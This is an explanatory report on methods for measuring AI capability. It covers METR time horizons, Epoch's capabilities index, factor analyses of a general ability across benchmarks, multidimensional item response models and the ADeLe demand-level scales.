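A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with this horizon also doesn't have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people similar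 amounts of time evidently differed in difficulty for GPT-5, and this variation reflects its jaggedness.

METR's main suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR averages the times of the people who succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable timings. For those, METR uses an expert's estimate of how long the task takes.

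The people METR times are typically new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Lewis notes that on some tasks taken from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more trustworthy than any single horizon. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

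By early 2026, leading models were becoming too capable for the suite to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new analysis that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

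### How horizons differ between fields

A week-long horizon applies to work similar to the tasks in METR's suite. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the range were a factor of 1,000, a system that could complete 40-hour software tasks would manage only tasks of about two and a half minutes in its weakest field. Listing a system's horizon in each field would give a capability profile in easily understood units.

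The time a task takes people doesn't predict AI success equally well in every domain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, often with less robust data than in the original study. Nguyen and Fithian note that human time had little correlation with AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos. If a system is as likely to fail a one-minute task as a one-hour task, there is no task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, so a time horizon has no useful meaning. The method therefore works best where roughly the same tasks are hard for AI and people, which is where jaggedness is mildest.

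It also needs a clear way to decide whether an attempt succeeded. Some of METR's new tasks depend on judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A person may need a week to design a good evaluation, but a week-long time horizon on software tasks evidently doesn't apply to that work.

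### Whether the units are equal

Progress by leading models is close to a straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential curve on METR's. Lewis argues that the two are essentially the same chart with different vertical axes, and that neither really measures AI capability. Better theory and measurement may eventually supply a true scale, as they did for temperature, but Lewis doesn't count on it.

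Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis's objection is that these equal steps come from the choice of the logistic curve. Some algebra makes the point. In the one-parameter model, replace the ability θ with A = e^θ and the difficulty b with B = e^b. The formula becomes:

P = A / (A + B)

Both versions make exactly the same predictions, so no test results can favour one over the other. But three systems with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale have abilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the second. Progress is steady on the first scale, while on the second the later step is nearly three times as large as the earlier one.

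One argument for the logistic scale is that its units have a definite meaning in the one-parameter model, where each unit multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every item. This doesn't hold for Epoch's index, because its benchmarks have different slopes. Lewis replies that even if Epoch found benchmarks with identical slopes, the units would measure success at answering benchmark questions. Equal gains in that may not be equal gains in mathematical or coding ability.

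Treating human time as a direct measure of capability gives odd results, even though it looks like a better unit because it has a true zero and every hour is equally long. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. Measured in doublings, the update is worth 1.3, compared with about 6.2 from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.5, which seems far more reasonable. Lewis suggests that the exponential curve reflects how people perform more than how AI improves. If the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder, then an AI that improves at a steady rate will show exponentially growing horizons.

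Whatever the length of tasks a system can do implies about its intelligence, it gives some indication of the system's usefulness, because employers pay for labour by the hour. But the two have been only loosely related. Time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026, while METR's measurements of how much AI sped up software engineers went from roughly −20% to roughly +20%, with many caveats.

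Nguyen and Fithian found more direct evidence of unequal units in METR's own data, which covered 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes a straight-line relationship, in which each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a curve whose slope could vary. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were little harder for AI models than two-minute ones. On all 12 measures they used, their model predicted results on held-out tasks better with the curve than with the straight line. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

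Lewis's objection largely doesn't apply to the flat stretch. Rescaling difficulty can change how large one step looks relative to another, but it can't create a difference between equally hard tasks. So an increase in horizon from 4 to 15 minutes was a small advance on any scale. Nobody knows whether the much longer tasks METR has now added contain another flat stretch or a steep one.

For many purposes, evaluators need only the order of the systems, which stays the same however the scale is stretched. But the order can't show whether progress has accelerated or whether one model was a bigger advance than another. To say how large a gain is, an evaluator can convert it into expected scores on particular tests. By Epoch's figures, a rise from 145 to 150 on the scale increases a model's expected score from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML.

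## Testing whether one general ability explains the scores

Epoch's index and METR's time horizon each sum up a system in one number. That works well only if systems that are better at one kind of task are usually better at the others. Psychologists have studied whether this is true of people for more than a century, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Researchers usually measure this tendency with the correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no such relationship. Across a wide range of human tests, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman proposed that a single general ability, g, explained the pattern.

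### How a general factor comes out of the correlations

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests in March 2024. Three of the tests are enough to show how the calculation works. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. GSM-8K is the set of grade-school maths problems, and the third test consists of questions about passages from European history.

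| Correlation | HellaSwag | GSM-8K | European history |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| GSM-8K | 0.58 | 1 | 0.68 |
| European history | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model:

1. Rescale each test so that the models average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each test then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the total is 3.
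2. Give each test a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Equal weights produce a sum with a variance of (3 + 2 × (0.58 + 0.79 + 0.68)) / 3 = 2.37.
3. Adjust the weights until the variance stops rising. The best weights here are 0.58, 0.55 and 0.61, and the variance is still 2.37 to two decimal places.
4. Divide by the total. This sum, the first component, accounts for 2.37 / 3 = 79% of the variance.
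5. Repeat the search among sums that are uncorrelated with the first. The second and third components account for 15% and 6%.

The weights are all positive and nearly equal, so the first component is close to a plain average of the three tests. Its 79% share of the variance is high partly because there are only three tests. Even if they were unrelated, each component would explain about 33%, compared with about 8% for twelve unrelated tests.

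Factor analysis is a related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. It assumes that a score is the general factor multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a part specific to that test. The correlation between two tests should then equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.82, 0.71 and 0.96 reproduce all three correlations in the table, and the average of their squares is the factor's share of the variance, 70%. This is lower than the first component's 79% because that component also includes some of the variance specific to each test.

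Three loadings can nearly always reproduce three correlations, so a fourth test is needed to check whether a single factor fits. WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two words fits a sentence, correlates at 0.69 with GSM-8K and 0.86 with European history. From these figures, a single factor predicts that WinoGrande's correlation with HellaSwag should be between 0.73 and 0.80. The actual correlation is 0.95, so the two common-sense tests share something besides general ability.

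Analysts often use parallel analysis to decide how many components or factors to keep. They generate random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep only the components or factors that are larger than at least 95% of those from the random scores.

### How strong the factor is in AI

Ilić and Gignac found that all 66 correlations among the 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, but that statistical model failed, and they instead used the general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading combined.

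The choice of tests explains part of the difference from people. Long tests contain less random error, which raises correlations, and the average correlation among the six shortest tests was only 0.63. Three of the 12 scores were knowledge composites that correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly the same test. None of the tests covered spatial ability. An evaluator can infer from this study that language models of early 2024 that were better at one kind of text question were usually better at other kinds, but not that the same holds for vision or long tasks.

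Epoch AI found a similar pattern across 17 newer benchmarks. The median rank correlation, which compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores, was also 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. A model's rank on a maths benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another maths benchmark.

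In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The five highest were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". If two models have the same general score, a buyer can use the developer as a weak clue to their strengths, but testing them directly would be much better.

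These percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests. For ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a first component of 95%. *Messier* (2026), which compares AI agents, found 55% when it combined its benchmarks into five groups, such as programming and office work, but only 25 to 34% when it used the rankings on individual benchmarks. Combining benchmarks tends to average out their quirks and random errors, so whatever they have in common accounts for more of the variation in scores.

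The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on the setup. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found a share of 74% for eight models that all used the same scaffold. This fell to 67% when the scaffolds varied as well, and a second component reflected the scaffold. A figure such as 66% therefore describes one collection of models, tests and setups, and an evaluator can raise it by choosing tests that resemble one another.

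Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) needed only two dimensions for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, although 77% of the scores in its table were missing. Its method used five benchmarks to predict the rest of a model's published scores, with a median error of about 4 points. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide which tests to run first. But half the errors are larger than that, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails.

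### Six structures compared

Most of these studies use total scores. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and compared six possible structures. The table gives two of its measures. Misfit measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions. The prediction score is the chance that a structure rates a right answer as more likely than a wrong one, tested on answers not used to fit it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

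| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through the benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

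Hardy and colleagues prefer a structure with one general ability plus benchmark-specific abilities that are unrelated to each other. A structure with six unrelated abilities and no general one predicted unseen answers just as well, so the reason to include a general ability is that it can explain the correlations between benchmarks, which unrelated abilities can't. The most flexible structure fit the data best but predicted poorly, which suggests that it fitted chance patterns in the data.

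None of the six structures accounted for all the links between questions. Some still fitted well after the researchers shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to the ability it measures. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by estimated general ability, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, though about 90% stayed within the top tenth. An evaluator can use a general factor to sort models into broad bands, but shouldn't rely on it to pick the best one.

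### Size, release date and the spread of models

A general factor may partly reflect which models are in the sample. If a study includes both very small and very large models, the large ones will score higher on nearly every test, so scores on different tests will be highly correlated.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses data from 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks to argue that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the average among people. Kearns also reports that the dominant factor split into two large ones when the analysis rescaled the scores and accounted for size. But it split in almost the same way with rescaling alone, so the rescaling seems to be responsible.

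Controlling for size may also remove a real general factor. If larger models are better at most things because they are larger, then size is a cause of general ability.

Developers rarely publish the size of leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. On a July 2026 leaderboard, 96 model configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the main factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to be confident that this was a real drop. Still, a general score is probably less informative for comparing models released in the same month than the 79% implies.

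In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. The argument uses scores from four benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Its figure is almost worthless as evidence, because random scores for four models on four tests would typically give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

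The earlier fall is better supported. With a fifth benchmark added and seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this to specialisation, but it would also happen if the models had become closer in overall ability. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability, with a standard deviation of 2, and an independent part specific to that test, with a standard deviation of 1. Any two tests then correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and the first component of four tests explains 85% of the variance. If the standard deviation of general ability halves to 1, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the first component's share to 62.5%, even though no model has specialised. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator would have to check whether the variation specific to each test had grown in absolute terms.

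### One deep ability, or many raised together

Even a strong general factor doesn't explain why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all.

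Test scores can show the same correlations with or without a general ability. If ten skills are unrelated, but some developers spend five times as much as others on every one of them, those developers' models will score higher on all ten tests. A factor analysis will then find a strong general factor even though no general ability produced the scores.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary, which few researchers deny, from g as a thing in the mind that causes the scores. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests correlate because each draws on many small processes and any two tests share some of them. In a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities help one another develop. Either mechanism could produce the pattern Spearman saw, even if it had no single cause.

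The early history of language models supports the deep reading. Models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rose reliably with model size, while most benchmark-specific factors barely rose.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor explained 82% of the variation among 83 models in six areas of creative work. It concludes that creativity is distinct from general capability, because the factor remained after controlling for scores on a letter-puzzle test. But a single puzzle test is a poor measure of general capability, so the creativity factor may largely be the general factor.

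Epoch AI cites its second component as evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models of the time were not exceptional at advanced maths, though Epoch AI calls this weak evidence. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would make less sense if every improvement carried over to every other skill, but Epoch AI notes that this spending is compatible with wide transfer. Hardy and colleagues provide a clearer case. The ability specific to their instruction-following benchmark depended on how developers had tuned a model and hardly at all on its size. The same tuning was associated with lower scores on the ability specific to a benchmark of reasoning about short stories.

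The evidence seems to fit a mixture, in which broad training lifts most skills and targeted training adds a good deal to some of them. An evaluator who wants to judge untested skills needs to know how much each kind of training contributes. A high general score is a reason to expect competence at an untested skill to the extent that the score comes from broad training. To the extent that it comes from targeted training, the evaluator should first ask whether the developer had any reason to work on that skill.

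### Weaknesses that every model shares

The ADeLe Team, which has developed its own way of measuring AI abilities, has a more basic objection to all these studies. Factor analysis relies on differences between the systems in the sample, so an ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, never appears as a factor. Psychologists can largely ignore this problem because the structure of human abilities changes little over time, whereas each generation of AI models may share different strengths and gaps.

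Four imaginary models show how much the method can miss.

| | Maths | Coding | Counting fingers | Recalling yesterday's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 35 | 10 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 74 | 20 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 95 | 90 | 24 | 0 |
| Typical adult | 50 | 20 | 99 | 95 |

All the models score the same on the memory test, so the analyst has to drop it. Scores on the other three tests rise almost perfectly together, and the first component explains more than 99% of their variance. The analysis also doesn't reflect that the finger-counting scores are very low by human standards, because its first step subtracts each test's average. The remaining differences show only that model 4 counts fingers better than model 1.

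A strong general factor can therefore coexist with severe jaggedness, because the factor describes how AI systems differ from one another and jaggedness describes how they differ from people. The ADeLe Team says that believing language models have only one to three underlying capabilities is inconsistent with believing they are jagged. That would be true if factor analysis counted every capability, but the team explains in its own objection why it doesn't.

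In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found both patterns in real models. Their analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks produced a general factor. They then gave ten models some tests that neuropsychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes known to be empty. With a full record of past moves, 11 people scored about 0.98 out of 1. GPT-5, given the same kind of record, scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when a text description accompanied the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on an easy image version, and its scores varied widely across three identical runs. On the text versions, the best models matched or beat the people.

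The baseline of eleven people is small, and newer models may do better. But an evaluator who had seen only the general factor would have had no reason to suspect that the models had trouble with images.

Adding benchmarks helps only if they test something different. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) shows mathematically that *n* benchmarks can capture at most *n* dimensions of ability, and fewer if they overlap. An evaluator needs a coverage table and a human baseline to find the gaps that all models share.

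### Telling the two readings apart

Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual that models haven't been trained on, then checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. A high correlation would favour the deep reading. But outsiders don't know what a model has been trained on. The evaluator would also need models of similar size and age, since a newer model may do better simply because its developer trained it on more things.

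Zhu proposes a related check for whether a new benchmark adds anything. The first step is to remove the trend over time and see whether the benchmark separates from the general factor. The second is to predict its scores from the other benchmarks, and compare how well several factors and a plain average do. Zhu tried this on four benchmarks of professional and agent work. They formed no factor of their own, but several factors explained 81% of the variation in their scores, compared with 77% for the average. This small advantage reversed under a different family of prediction methods. For ranking current models on such work, a plain average therefore works nearly as well as several factors. The check doesn't show why, since one set of scores could predict another with or without a single general ability.

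An experiment on training would be more decisive. Kearns notes that observed scores can't establish causation, and that researchers would have to intervene in the models to do so. A developer could list skills far from coding, train one copy of a model only on coding and another on the same amount of ordinary text, and then test both copies on coding and the listed skills. If the coding-trained copy scored 20 points higher than the other on coding and 10 points higher on the distant skills, that would be strong evidence of a deep ability. A 20-point lead on coding alone would favour the contingent reading.

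The distant tests would need simple answer formats and generous token limits. Otherwise the copy trained on coding might score higher only because it had become better at following instructions or finishing within the limit. The developer should also repeat the experiment with a different starting skill, because coding skill may transfer to other work more easily than musical skill does.

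## Measuring several abilities at once

One general score can't distinguish a system that is good at mathematics and bad with images from a system with the opposite profile. Multidimensional item response theory distinguishes them by estimating several abilities for each system. This requires extra assumptions, most importantly about what happens when a task needs two skills and the system has only one.

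### Whether a strength makes up for a weakness

In a compensatory model, a strong skill makes up for a weak one. Someone with a good sense of direction can still cross a city despite a poor memory for street names. In a non-compensatory model, every skill the task requires has to be good enough. A brilliant physicist who can't read German will fail a physics exam written in German.

With two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, the formulas are:

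Compensatory: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ − b))

Non-compensatory: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − b₁)) × 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₂ − b₂))

The compensatory formula weights each ability by how much the item relies on it, using w₁ and w₂, then adds the results and compares the total with a single difficulty, b. The non-compensatory formula compares each ability with its own difficulty to get a chance of success, then multiplies the two chances.

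A maths problem set out as a diagram could have both weights at 1 and all the difficulties at 0. System H is excellent at maths and bad at reading diagrams. System J is slightly better at both than the item requires.

| System | Maths | Reading diagrams | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 3 | −2 | 73% | 11% |
| J | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 39% |

H and J are equally likely to solve this item under the compensatory model, but J is more than three times as likely as H to solve it under the non-compensatory model.

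The choice of formula also affects the profile, because evaluators infer abilities from scores. Suppose we know that H's maths ability is 3, and H solves 30% of such problems. The compensatory formula then puts its diagram reading at −3.8, a severe weakness, while the non-compensatory formula puts it at −0.8, a mild one.

The scores also don't determine what the abilities are. An analyst could describe H by the sum of its two abilities (1) and the difference between them (5), adjust the weights to match, and predict the same score on every test. Requiring all the weights to be positive rules out some of these alternatives, but usually not all.

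### People and AI on four axes

In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended the Epoch Capabilities Index to four abilities and put people on the same scales as AI. A single scale doesn't suit both groups, because whichever group it ranks higher, it will be badly wrong about either GPQA Diamond or ARC-AGI-1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, skilled people from other fields score 22%, slightly worse than guessing, and the best model scores 95%. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, skilled people score 98% and many models do far worse.

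The lab used a compensatory formula with a guessing floor, c:

Expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − b))

The test-takers include nine groups of people, which the lab calls tiers. They range from average people to skilled generalists, domain experts, top performers and committees of experts, with two tiers for high-school students. Some human scores come from very few people. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the skilled generalist is one computer science PhD student "who does not especially like mathematics", and the domain expert is one student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

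The lab didn't choose the axes in advance. It fitted the model and named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | Above average people, about level with skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Science questions such as GPQA, and FrontierMath | Above every human tier |
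| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests such as BoolQ | Below people, but current models haven't taken the defining tests |

Every model since 2023 scores above every human tier on the science axis, so the result there is less impressive than it looks. The lab attributes this to the benchmarks, which test broad recall more than the ability to do research. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, chemists with PhDs scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

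The human lead in fluid intelligence is also uncertain. The lab's table has no ARC-AGI score for domain experts, so their position on this axis is based largely on the assumption that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. AI models have improved since August, and the best now score far above the average person's 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

The lab needed assumptions like this because it had little data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the lab had to estimate four abilities from an average of about six scores per test-taker. Repeated runs of the calculation converged on two different sets of axes.

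The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first is that an expert is at least as good as a generalist on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The data cannot override this ordering of the human tiers. The second is an expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the previous one, by more when more time separates them, but the data can override it. With only the first assumption, different runs still produced different axes, and predictions of left-out scores did not improve. With both, all the runs produced the same four axes and the predictions improved.

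The four-axis version predicts held-out scores much better than a single axis does. Part of that advantage presumably comes from puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, which the lab normally excludes from its one-axis version.

The lab also tried a non-compensatory version, but the calculation did not converge. A mixture of the two approaches worked only under heavy constraints and predicted less accurately. These results don't show that AI systems' strengths make up for their weaknesses, because the lab fitted total scores for whole benchmarks, which can hide whether they do. If half of a benchmark's questions need only maths and the other half need only diagram reading, H's maths ability will raise its total score without helping it read any of the diagrams.

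Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six. On average, they put people 2.71 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.71 units higher on fluid intelligence, and they fitted the scores equally well. According to these four runs, the best models still have lower fluid intelligence than average people and will soon pass every human tier in agentic work. According to the other six, models will reach expert level in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and pass committees of experts in agentic work by mid-2027. Because a run tends to stay with the first solution it finds, the six-to-four split doesn't mean that the majority has a 60% chance of being right. Forecasts that use these dates should therefore include both versions.

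### Eighteen abilities defined in advance

Researchers can avoid searching for axes by deciding what the abilities are before they test anything. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did this with a method called ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels". The journal Nature published the study in April 2026. The method has four steps:

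1. **Write the scales.** Each of 18 scales describes something that a task can demand, from level 0 (not needed) to level 5 and above. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are how unusual a task is and how long it takes. A classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might get level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for reasoning with numbers.
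2. **Rate the items.** GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average.
3. **Draw success curves.** The researchers ran 15 models on all the questions. For each scale and level, they kept only the questions that demanded no more than that level on any other scale, and plotted the share that the model got right. The model's ability is the level at which its success rate falls to 50%.
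4. **Predict new results.** For each model, a program learned from the ratings which questions the model was likely to get right. It also used the chance of answering each question correctly by guessing.

Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and got 62% of the questions on that curve right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the success rate at each difficulty level and the ability of 4.3 would stay the same.

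An ADeLe profile also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, so it can reveal a weakness that all models share, which factor analysis misses.

Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Training in step-by-step reasoning improved logic and maths, as expected, but also the ability to pick out relevant information and to model other minds. The evidence for this last improvement is thin, since only about 300 questions tested it.

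Zhou and colleagues scored the predictions with AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hardy and colleagues used the same kind of score to compare their six structures. Zhou and colleagues compared ADeLe with two programs that predicted success from the text of the question. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What the program had to predict | ADeLe ratings | Simple word statistics | A fine-tuned Llama model |
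|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

ADeLe outperforms the fine-tuned model only on unfamiliar tasks, but those matter most for judging general capability. It did less well with reasoning models, scoring 0.71 on unseen benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Of the two, o1 is more like today's leading systems.

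In a summary for Microsoft, the ADeLe Team reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

These results support the ratings more than the ability profiles, because the prediction program isn't given a model's 18 abilities. It uses the demands of each question and learns from the model's successes and failures how those demands combine. This avoids having to choose between compensatory and non-compensatory formulas, but it doesn't show how well the abilities alone would predict performance. The program may not need all 18 scales either. In the supplement to the Nature paper, Zhou and colleagues report that the six most useful inputs, including the chance of guessing correctly, predicted nearly as well as the full set, with a loss of 0.01 to 0.03 on average.

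The profiles are also less certain at the top. Few questions reached level 5, and o1 answered 84% of the whole set correctly, so some abilities came out above the level of nearly all the questions. The researchers had to assume that success falls to zero by level 20, and their estimates of those abilities depend partly on that assumption. The newest of the 15 models are of o1's generation, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since. Today's leading systems would probably answer nearly every question correctly, so the researchers would need harder questions to find where those systems fail.

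Another limit is that a profile can show unevenness between abilities but not within one. The scales describe demands as people understand them, so a question that people find trivial gets low ratings. For example, deciding whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger demands very little reasoning with numbers, so ADeLe would predict success for the models that Karpathy saw get it wrong.

### Benchmarks that test something else

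The ratings can also show what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues wanted a benchmark to cover a wide range of levels on the abilities it claims to measure and to demand little of anything else. Few benchmarks did both. A Chinese civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, covers too narrow a range of levels to show where a model's reasoning starts to fail.

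The ADeLe team gave 14 benchmarks a validity score. The published scores match the number of abilities both claimed for a benchmark and actually measured by it, divided by the number either claimed or measured. SciBench, a set of science problems, scored highest, at 40%. Omni-Math scored 33%, ChemLLMBench 25%, and MMLU-Pro and a maths benchmark 17% each. The other nine, including the SAT and the law school admission test, scored zero.

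Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) summarises this as showing that current benchmarks don't measure what they claim to. That is a fair warning against assuming that a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. But a benchmark's score falls with every extra ability it tests, and most useful work needs several abilities at once, so a law exam with a score of zero may still be a good guide to how well a system handles law exams.

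The ratings help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. According to the ADeLe Team, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the tests demand very different levels of logic, abstraction and knowledge. The team concludes that AI can reason up to a point, and that the useful question is where that point lies for each model.

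### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

A profile should predict results that the evaluator hasn't seen. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, a dataset they call WILD. They then repeatedly set ten models aside, fitted a multidimensional statistical model to the answers of the other 55, and tried to predict the ten models' scores from a few of their answers.

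Their formula is compensatory and gives each model a general ability, θ_g, which counts on every question, plus some narrower abilities:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ_g + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + … − b))

Here a is the question's discrimination, b is its difficulty, and each k is the weight of a narrower ability. The program chose the questions one at a time, each time picking the one whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty about the tasks it had to predict.

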